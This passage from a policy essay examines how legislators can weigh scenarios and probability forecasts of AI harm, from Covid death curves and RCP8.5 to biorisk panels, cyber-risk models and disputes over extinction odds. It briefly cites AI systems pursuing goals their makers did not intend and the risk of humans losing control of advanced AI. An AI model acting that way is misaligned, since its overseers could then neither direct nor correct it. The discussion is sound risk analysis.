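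SPI-M-O, the group of academic modellers that advised the government, then began work on a new worst case. Its *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) lists the assumptions that each infected person would initially infect 1.3 to 1.5 others, that winter would raise transmission by about 10%, and that the government would add no restrictions after early October. Between 9 and 19 October, four modelling teams produced curves of daily deaths in England. The highest, by Cambridge University and Public Health England, peaked at about 4,000 a day.

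Somebody leaked the curves of daily deaths to the BBC. On Saturday 31 October, Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, showed them on television at the press conference where Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) carry the caption "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS". Johnson told viewers that without action deaths could reach several thousand a day. SPI-M-O summarised the curves as showing about 2,000 deaths a day, and recommended its six-week projections for understanding the near future.

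On 3 November the Labour MP Graham Stringer told Vallance at a committee hearing that the graph had "frightened a lot of people" (Research Professional News, *MPs question the chief scientific and medical advisers*). Vallance replied that he had presented it as a scenario and regretted it if that had not come across (ITV News, *Vallance says daily death models are not intended to 'scare people'*, 2020). Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, accepted that deaths would probably stay below 4,000 a day but called a return to the spring peak of 1,073 "entirely realistic". The House of Commons approved the lockdown the next day by 516 votes to 38.

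MPs had little time to check the evidence because the government published the sources for the slides three days after showing them, the day before the vote. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* reports that Johnson had cited the reasonable worst case although the government had not openly shared its data and assumptions. The regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to Vallance on 5 November that late or missing information could confuse the public, and Vallance (2020), in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, agreed that timely publication mattered. In the House of Lords, the health minister Lord Bethell accepted the regulator's points but rejected any suggestion that the modelling was political or erroneous (Hansard, *Covid-19*, 2020).

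Some criticism of the curves was fair. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the values for 1 November off the graph. The most alarming curve, which peaked at 4,000 deaths a day, was already too high when Vallance showed it. It gave about 1,000 deaths for 1 November, while the actual average was just over 200. The Warwick and London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine curves were close, at 234 and 266. New restrictions cannot explain a fivefold error after about three weeks because, as SPI-M-O itself notes, past infections determine most of what happens over such a period.

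Other critics judged projections against outcomes under different policies. Hacked Off's *The Daily Mail's coronavirus coverage contained serious distortions* (2020) describes an article that compared official projections with the deaths that followed and concluded that officials had exaggerated. The projections assumed no new measures, but the country had introduced some. Deaths after new measures cannot show that a no-action scenario was wrong, which also makes it hard to hold its writers to account. The fairest check is to compare the projection with deaths in the early period, before any new policy could have an effect.

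Even the figures SPI-M-O recommended were confusingly labelled. Its *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) calls them the group's "best assessment" of the next six weeks if current trends continued, and says in the same paragraph that they are not forecasts. The government soon corrected the top of the projected range from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*.

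The argument came back a year later with the Omicron variant. In December 2021 SPI-M-O gave a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day in England at the peak if ministers added no restrictions. They added none, and the peak was below 300. The journalist Fraser Nelson asked Graham Medley, who chaired the group, why it had not modelled a milder variant, and Medley answered that modellers generally model what officials ask them to. Ministers choosing between options have little use for a scenario that requires no decision, but a range that leaves it out doesn't show how low deaths could be. Medley told Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* that modellers were "quite good" on the next few weeks and "very poor" beyond the next few months.

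### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In the Covid episode, politicians and journalists dropped the caption within days. Climate researchers dropped it from one of their own scenarios over about a decade. Around 2011 they agreed on four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The highest is RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it produces by the end of the century. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi and colleagues, 2011) described a pathway with a large population, slow progress in energy technology and very heavy coal use, and placed it near the top of the published scenarios without climate policy.

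The other three pathways all included some climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare a world with policy to one without it used RCP8.5. Many papers and reports called it "business as usual", although it was an extreme version of a future without new policy. Using it as the baseline inflates the apparent benefit of a climate law, because the law seems to avoid more damage.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5 requires a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They put warming at around 3°C under existing policies, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* because total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it. That is a fair reason to use it to study the next few decades,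 but fifteen years of agreement is weak evidence about coal use in the 2080s. In 2021 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, rated the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

The mistake had political consequences. The US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment used RCP8.5 alongside a lower pathway, but the White House dismissed it as largely based on "the most extreme scenario". In May 2025 an executive order on scientific standards cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. Opponents of climate policy could make that complaint without disputing any climate measurements. AI safety advocates who present Take-Off as the default would invite the same response.

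### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found a reason why readers mistake scenarios in particular for forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations that year.

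The average estimate, a geometric mean, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. The second figure cannot be higher if the estimates are consistent, because every future with both events is also a future with the suspension:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

The analysts rated an invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations as more likely than a break in relations alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion made the scenario less likely, but it also made it easier to believe because it gave the analysts a cause for the break. Poland was under martial law at the time, which probably made the scenario more believable still.

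No analyst saw both questions, so none gave contradictory answers. In another test in the same paper, 65% of respondents made the error when they estimated percentages of a group, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted each description. Still, legislators usually read one story about AI, with its causes and characters, and like the analysts in Istanbul they have no plainer version to compare it with.

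### The planners' reply

Scenario planners answer that a scenario's likelihood does not matter, because its purpose is to help people prepare. GO-Science argues that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown, more data and calculation will not produce a reliable probability. A policy team can still use scenarios to ask where its plan would fail.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The predictions are unstable. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Rewording the same definition can shift the predicted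 date by 10 to 15 years. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power give central dates in the 2030s.

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use such forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for, rather than build a policy around a single date. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also want reassessment triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Their most useful advice for a legislature is to ask conditional questions, because members learn little from a 20% chance of an event unless they also learn how a particular law would change that probability.

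The reply works better for plans than for budgets. Officials can cheaply rehearse a response to an unlikely disaster, and a legislature can require them to. But full preparation costs more, and nobody can afford it for every plausible future. Sarma and colleagues would choose futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, but calling a future plausible is itself a rough judgement of its probability.

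Experiments on scenario planning support part of the planners' case. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) found that people who worked through several scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps those who start out overconfident. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with transport experts who judged long-term investments. The experts' confidence did not fall overall, but they became more favorable to an investment if it did well in the scenario they considered and less favorable if it did badly. They also moved toward more flexible options. Planners hope for these changes, but the results also mean that whoever picks the scenario influences the experts' judgment.

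Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). The experts raised their estimates for one outcome after another until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts were the most susceptible to this, because they could imagine each scenario coming true.

### The example bill in three futures

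The example bill, with its invented cost of $40 million a year, can also be presented as a set of scenarios. The table describes three invented futures for a single year and prices ordinary incidents at the invented average of $7.4 million.

| Future | What happens | Cost of the harm | Share the bill must prevent to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 2 ordinary incidents | $15 million | 271% |
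| Busy year | 50 ordinary incidents | $369 million | 11% |
| Bank raid | 10 ordinary incidents, and thieves use an AI model to steal $1 billion overnight | $1.07 billion | 3.7% |

A member can safely conclude that the bill would cost more than it saves in the quiet year even if it worked perfectly, and that in the busy year it would need to stop about one incident in nine to break even. The table doesn't show how often each kind of year occurs. Averaging the three costs gives $486 million, which assumes a billion-dollar theft every third year. With 10 ordinary incidents a year and the invented 2% chance of catastrophe, the expected cost is $94 million, about a fifth as much.

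The 3.7% is the most tempting figure to use but also the most misleading, because it is conditional on the raid. It applies to a bill that Congress passes knowing that the theft is coming. Before the year starts, the chance of any catastrophe is 2%.

The raid is also only one possible catastrophe. Suppose, using invented proportions, that half of all catastrophes are thefts, half of those thefts hit banks, and half of those bank thefts happen overnight. The chance of the raid is then an eighth of 2%, or 0.25% a year (once in 400 years). A member who has just read about emptied accounts and panicking customers will probably guess much higher, and might even put the raid above the 2% for all catastrophes.

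The scenario can still improve the bill. If the draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, the regulator could hear about the theft two weeks after the money was gone. A member who noticed this could move to shorten the deadline to a few hours for thefts in progress. The change would cost very little, so it would be worth making whether the yearly chance of such a raid were 2% or 0.02%.

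## Probability forecasts of AI harm

Legislators can shorten a reporting deadline without knowing how likely a bank raid is, but to vote on the whole $40 million bill they need some estimate of how often the harm would happen, which a probability forecast supplies. Forecasts now cover AI harms ranging from next year's cybercrime losses to human extinction, and some are far easier to check than others.

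### What makes a forecast usable

A legislator can use a forecast if it gives a date, comes from people whose past forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and defines the event precisely enough that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, shows how much the definition of a forecast event matters. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because both models were already public, but it could have fulfilled a vaguer forecast that "governments will step in".

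A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score. It squares the difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (stated chance − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09, and one who gives it 60% scores 0.16. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so scores 0.21 on average, while one who exaggerates to 90% scores 0.25.

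The rule works poorly for a rare, one-off event. The table scores three invented forecasts of a catastrophe for a single year.

| Stated chance | Score if no catastrophe happens | Score if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 |

In a year without a catastrophe, all three forecasters score almost perfectly, and the one who gave the lowest chance scores best. If a catastrophe happens, all three score badly, and the one who gave the highest chance scores best. Neither result shows who was right, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

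Waiting longer hardly helps to distinguish a 0.1% yearly chance of harm from a 1% chance. It would take about 330 years without the harm before that record was 20 times as likely under the lower chance as under the higher one, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

Calibration tests get around this by pooling many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen. If the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none will, so a forecaster who sees none has probably been overstating rare risks. But the 300 events will be things like bank failures and coups, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

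### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

The most useful AI forecasts for legislators so far concern epidemics. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the chance would change if AI reached certain abilities and if governments and companies took certain precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

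| If | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| no condition is set | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| the same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The last two rows come close to giving legislators the comparison they need, between the harm with a policy and the harm without it. The safeguards lower the yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points, which means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. That reduction comes from several measures combined, so the sponsor of a bill that only required screening could not claim all of it.

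Most of the panel thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Yet when the institute surveyed another 77 forecasters later that year, their median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters gave the test result less weight once an AI had achieved it than when they were imagining it.

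The later survey also included a forecast that researchers could check within months, which is rare in this field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, some with only the internet and the others with AI models as well.

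| Share of novices who completed the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups of forecasters expected AI to help beginners with lab work, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, came closest to the result. Experts overestimated AI's help in the trial after underestimating how soon it would pass a difficult biology test.

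Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the original spread of estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

### Panels on wider harm

Respondents to the 2026 survey also estimated the chance of a much broader event, that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of coming by 2035. The experts' figures imply a chance of about 4% a year.

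A sponsor could not simply quote the 62% in support of a law like California's SB 53. The survey's damage threshold is $100 billion, compared with $1 billion in the law, and the law counts only listed kinds of incident. Some events would meet both definitions, but each also covers events that the other excludes.

Definitions also help explain why another 2026 panel sounded more alarmed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts surveyed by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. The survey's definition of a catastrophe included a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, but also "civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy". Honest observers could disagree in 2031 about whether a country had suffered such damage.

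The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, meaning one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer was 1% in a slow scenario, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% in a rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

Forecasters' records on short-run questions give little help in choosing whom to believe about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the results of a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the AI progress that later occurred on four tests, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. Across all subjects, individual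 forecasters did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, including extinction.

### Building a probability from its parts

Instead of asking for the chance of a catastrophe directly, an analyst can break the harm into parts that are easier to estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose doing this in six steps, which they developed on cyberattacks:

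1. Choose the scenarios. Types of attacker, target and attack method gave 560 possible combinations, so the researchers kept a small set that was realistic and likely to show where AI matters.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate those factors without AI, using records of past attacks, and have a specialist check them. As a test, the researchers slipped three false figures into a list of 12 probabilities, and the specialist objected to all three.
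4. Choose a measure of AI ability, such as the hardest task an AI can solve on a standard hacking test.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI could solve that task and nothing harder. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They discuss their answers and then estimate again.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible yearly losses with chances attached.

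Suppose one of the example bill's ordinary incidents is an attack that succeeds only if the criminals break in (40%), spread through the network (50%) and get paid (50%). With these invented figures, the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%.

| Factor (all invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks per group each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
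| Average damage | $7.4 million | $7.4 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $74 million | $266 million |

None of the factors grows by more than 60%, yet the total becomes 3.6 times as large. Errors multiply in the same way, so four estimates that are each slightly too high can make the total far too high.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used estimates from an AI model playing five different experts.

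On the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was in places more than ten times the AI model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but the breakdown shows where the estimates differ, which two single forecasts of "2%" and "20%" would not. The AI model's estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

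Murray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. It probably understates heavy-tailed losses, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss and leave out the spread of individual losses. It also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks presumably attract more criminals.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating only the order of magnitude, rather than a precise percentage, where data are missing. This is more honest, but it may not settle a vote. If assessors put the yearly chance of the example bill's hypothetical $1 billion catastrophe between 1% and 10%, the expected loss is between $10 million and $100 million a year, and the bill's $40 million cost falls inside that range.

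### Pricing catastrophes that nobody has seen

Somebody must still think of a scenario before it can be broken into factors. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a standing process for this, called "dark speculation". They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. The process is meant to move events from the third group into the second.

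An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that has not happened, such as a subway attack with a nerve agent that a terrorist made with AI's help. Insurance underwriters who did not write the account estimate the event's yearly probability and cost, and keep updating their estimates for catastrophes that have happened. The agency adds up the expected losses from the imagined and observed events, publishes the total with the accounts, and repeats the process with a new account. The Treasury already does something similar when it asks insurers about a bomb in Atlanta, but they estimate only the loss.

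An analyst who doesn't speculate about possible catastrophes leaves out the expected losses from any they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. If underwriters gave each of five catastrophes a made-up 0.1% chance per year and a loss of $1 billion, the five would add $5 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who would have thought of only one of them would miss $4 million of that.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that there is "no reality check" on an imagined loss. They assume in their mathematics that underwriters' errors average out to zero, which is optimistic. Underwriters may also commit the conjunction fallacy, so adding up the probabilities of detailed stories could produce a total that is much too high. Underwriters could limit this by first estimating the chance of any attack of that general kind and then keeping the stories' total probability from exceeding it.

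### The case against extinction odds

The best-known argument against using such numbers in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. It concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They argue that a probability alone doesn't provide one, so the forecaster must be able to explain where it came from. They consider three possible sources for the probability and reject all three.

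One basis for a probability forecast is past experience. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers, known as a reference class. No similar records exist for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

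Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that the parts of an AI catastrophe have precedents, even if the whole does not. AI already beats people at some tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and more capable species have wiped out others. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each part and multiplying. But multiplying also compounds the uncertainty. If each of three parts could reasonably be assigned a probability from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

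A tested theory can also provide a probability. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, though nobody has seen one hit the Earth, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would cause a global disaster. No comparable theory connects today's AI to extinction. Models like Murray's are a step toward such a theory for cyberattacks, but the estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

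Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. In a larger survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI models give estimates that are much closer together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the researchers' question and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts, researchers or the like, so a legislative aide who gets similar answers from several chatbots probably doesn't have independent confirmation.

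Narayanan and Kapoor next argue that track records can't show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters predicting many events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The first forecaster always gives the true chance. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates the chance of any rarer event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score.

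That figure is too high because it is based on two forecasters answering different questions, so luck in the questions hides a small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%, and an examiner could ask just those. A habit of overstating rare events is therefore detectable in principle. In practice, the main obstacle is still the lack of a reference class, since nobody has 1,000 past events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

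The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some competitions also use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so it is safer to aim high.

The last point is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by answering about 5%. That is far above 0.1%, but it is also the right number for calculating an expected loss. The tournament results also count against the point, since superforecasters, who gave the lower odds of extinction, underestimated AI progress the most.

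Tokson's broader reply is that governments have long regulated risks they could not measure, including pandemics and genetic modification. He favors choosing the policy with the best worst case. This rule works when a policy is cheap or its worst case is mild. It gives no clear answer if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, restrictions on AI development would increase the risk of extinction. But that belief is also a forecast about a unique event, and they cannot support it any better than the forecasts they criticize.

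Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most experts gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or its equivalent. In the data that Kauk used, the median researcher gave 5%. Tokson's case doesn't need the higher figure, since even a 1% chance would justify considerable precaution, but the difference shows how easily one number from a survey can be taken as the view of experts in general.

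Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI's economic effects or test results can help with lower-stakes policy, because those events recur and forecasters can build a track record. The table shows how much the available forecasts differ in this respect.

| Event | Median forecast | When anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI causes extinction or similar, no date (AI researchers) | 5% | No deadline |
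| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2050 (experts) | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid | By the end of 2050 |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (experts) | 62% | When it happens, or the end of 2050 |
| People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 (experts) | 0.3% | The end of 2028 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 (experts) | $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if rapid | 2027 |

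The cybercrime forecast is the only one a legislature can check soon and then use to judge the same panel's next forecast. Checking the epidemic forecast after 2028 will show little, since a year without an epidemic is about as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%. Still, the epidemic forecast concerns an event legislators can picture, with known causes and countermeasures, so an argument against extinction odds does not automatically apply to it.

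### One bill, three forecasters

For the example bill, the choice of forecaster can decide the vote. Suppose three forecasters give different yearly chances of the invented $1 billion catastrophe. The last column adds the cost of 10 ordinary incidents a year, at the invented average of $7.4 million each.

| Forecaster's yearly chance | Expected loss from catastrophes | Would the $40 million bill pay for itself by preventing every catastrophe? | Share of all harm it must prevent to break even |
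|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | No | 53% |
| 2% | $20 million | No | 43% |
| 10% | $100 million | Yes | 23% |

If only catastrophes are counted, the result depends on whether their yearly chance is above or below 4%, and past incidents can't show which it is. Counting ordinary incidents as well makes the result depend less on whose forecast is used. A sponsor who can show that the bill would prevent half of all harm therefore has to persuade lawmakers of much less about catastrophes.

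Whether the bill passes still depends on how the three forecasts are combined. The median is 2%, so the expected loss is $20 million and the bill fails. The simple average is 4.03%, so the expected loss is $40.3 million and the bill just passes. The average is the better choice for a member who thinks each forecaster equally likely to be right, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. However, one extreme forecast can dominate the average. If the highest forecast were 20% instead of 10%, the expected loss would rise to $74 million. Panels usually report medians, which limit the influence of extreme answers but can hide their effect on the expected loss. Among the 1,321 researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

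### Conditional forecasts

The three forecasters may disagree partly because they expect different levels of AI capability. The one who says 0.1% may expect AI to stay weak, and the one who says 10% may expect it to become very capable. A conditional forecast separates the question of how capable AI will become from the question of how dangerous it would be at a given level of capability.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that all three agree that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10% if AI reaches a certain hacking ability and 0.1% if it doesn't. If the chance that AI has that ability this year is 19%, the overall chance is:

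0.19 × 10% + 0.81 × 0.1% ≈ 2%

The forecasters now disagree only about the 19%, which is easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe. The calculation also suggests a different bill, one that takes effect only when AI reaches the ability. Suppose the law would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 3% once AI has the ability. It would then save $70 million in a year when AI has the ability and at most $1 million in any other year. A law that always applies would cost $40 million a year and save about $13 million a year on average. The conditional law would save almost as much and cost less than $8 million a year on average.

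Many AI companies make if-then commitments to add safeguards when their models reach a dangerous ability. Murray and colleagues object that such commitments don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a condition is met and if it isn't, and it can also supply probabilities for the rows of a conditional table.

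Conditional forecasts can also correct for assumptions about policy. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A low forecast that assumes new laws is a poor argument against passing them. Legislators should therefore ask for two forecasts, one assuming the bill passes and one assuming it doesn't.

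Forecasters asked "What is the chance of a catastrophe if this bill passes?" may reason that a legislature would pass it only after a frightening incident, and their higher estimates would make the bill look dangerous. They should instead estimate the risk for the same world with and without the bill. Even then, only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can score the other forecast.

The condition should be closely connected to the harm. The virology test was a poor choice in hindsight, because AI passed it years early and forecasters barely reacted. The Active Site trial is more promising. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that the trial was repeated with newer AI models. If 5% of the novices using AI completed the core tasks, the median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. If 25% did, compared with 5% of those using only the internet, it was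 0.7%, and if half did, it was 1.3%. The forecasters expected about 7% to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A legislature that paid for the trial every year would know beforehand roughly what risk to infer from each result.

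## How politicians and officials read numbers

A forecast or a cost table helps a legislature only if members read it roughly as the analyst meant it. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same facts in different forms and comparing their judgements. None of the experiments concerned AI, and few of the participants held elected office. For example, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, surveyed US local government employees by email in November 2025. The response rate was 0.7%, and about 43 of the 1,713 respondents were elected politicians.

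Most other studies used civil servants, military officers or the general public. Officials' habits matter, because staff write the briefings that members read. But a staff analyst doesn't have to defend a vote to constituents, which may affect how much weight the analyst gives a number.

### Large effects outweigh good evidence

Spohn and colleagues showed each participant tables comparing two invented programs in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing. The tables listed 15 facts about each program and its evaluation, which the researchers varied at random. Participants then chose which program, if any, they would recommend.

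| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favorable instead of unfavorable politics | +8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

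Participants also rated programs with large effects as better studied, although the researchers had assigned the quality of the evidence at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. It suggests that people can mistake a weak method for a sound one when the result is dramatic. This is a reason to worry about figures like the Senate committee staff's estimate, made with ChatGPT, that AI could destroy nearly 100 million jobs.

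A large effect was also over 10 percentage points more likely to win a recommendation when it was stated as a percentage change than as a change in percentage points. Suppose the example bill halved the invented 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Its sponsor could say it cuts the risk by 50%, and an opponent could say it cuts the risk by one percentage point. Both would be right, but the experiment suggests that the sponsor's version would win more support.

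In pilot tests, participants chose in much the same way from tables with fewer than 10 facts as from tables with more than 20, which suggests that readers didn't look at the effect first just because they were too busy to read all 15 facts. The low response rate is a more serious limit, because people who answer a survey about evidence probably care about evidence more than their colleagues do.

### Good news and error margins

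Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, interviewed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

Participants first said how much they expected an invented program to raise school enrollment. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies, which on average were either better or worse than their guess. The results came with narrow error margins, wide ones or none. Finally, participants gave a new estimate. Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved with a weight, k:

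New estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

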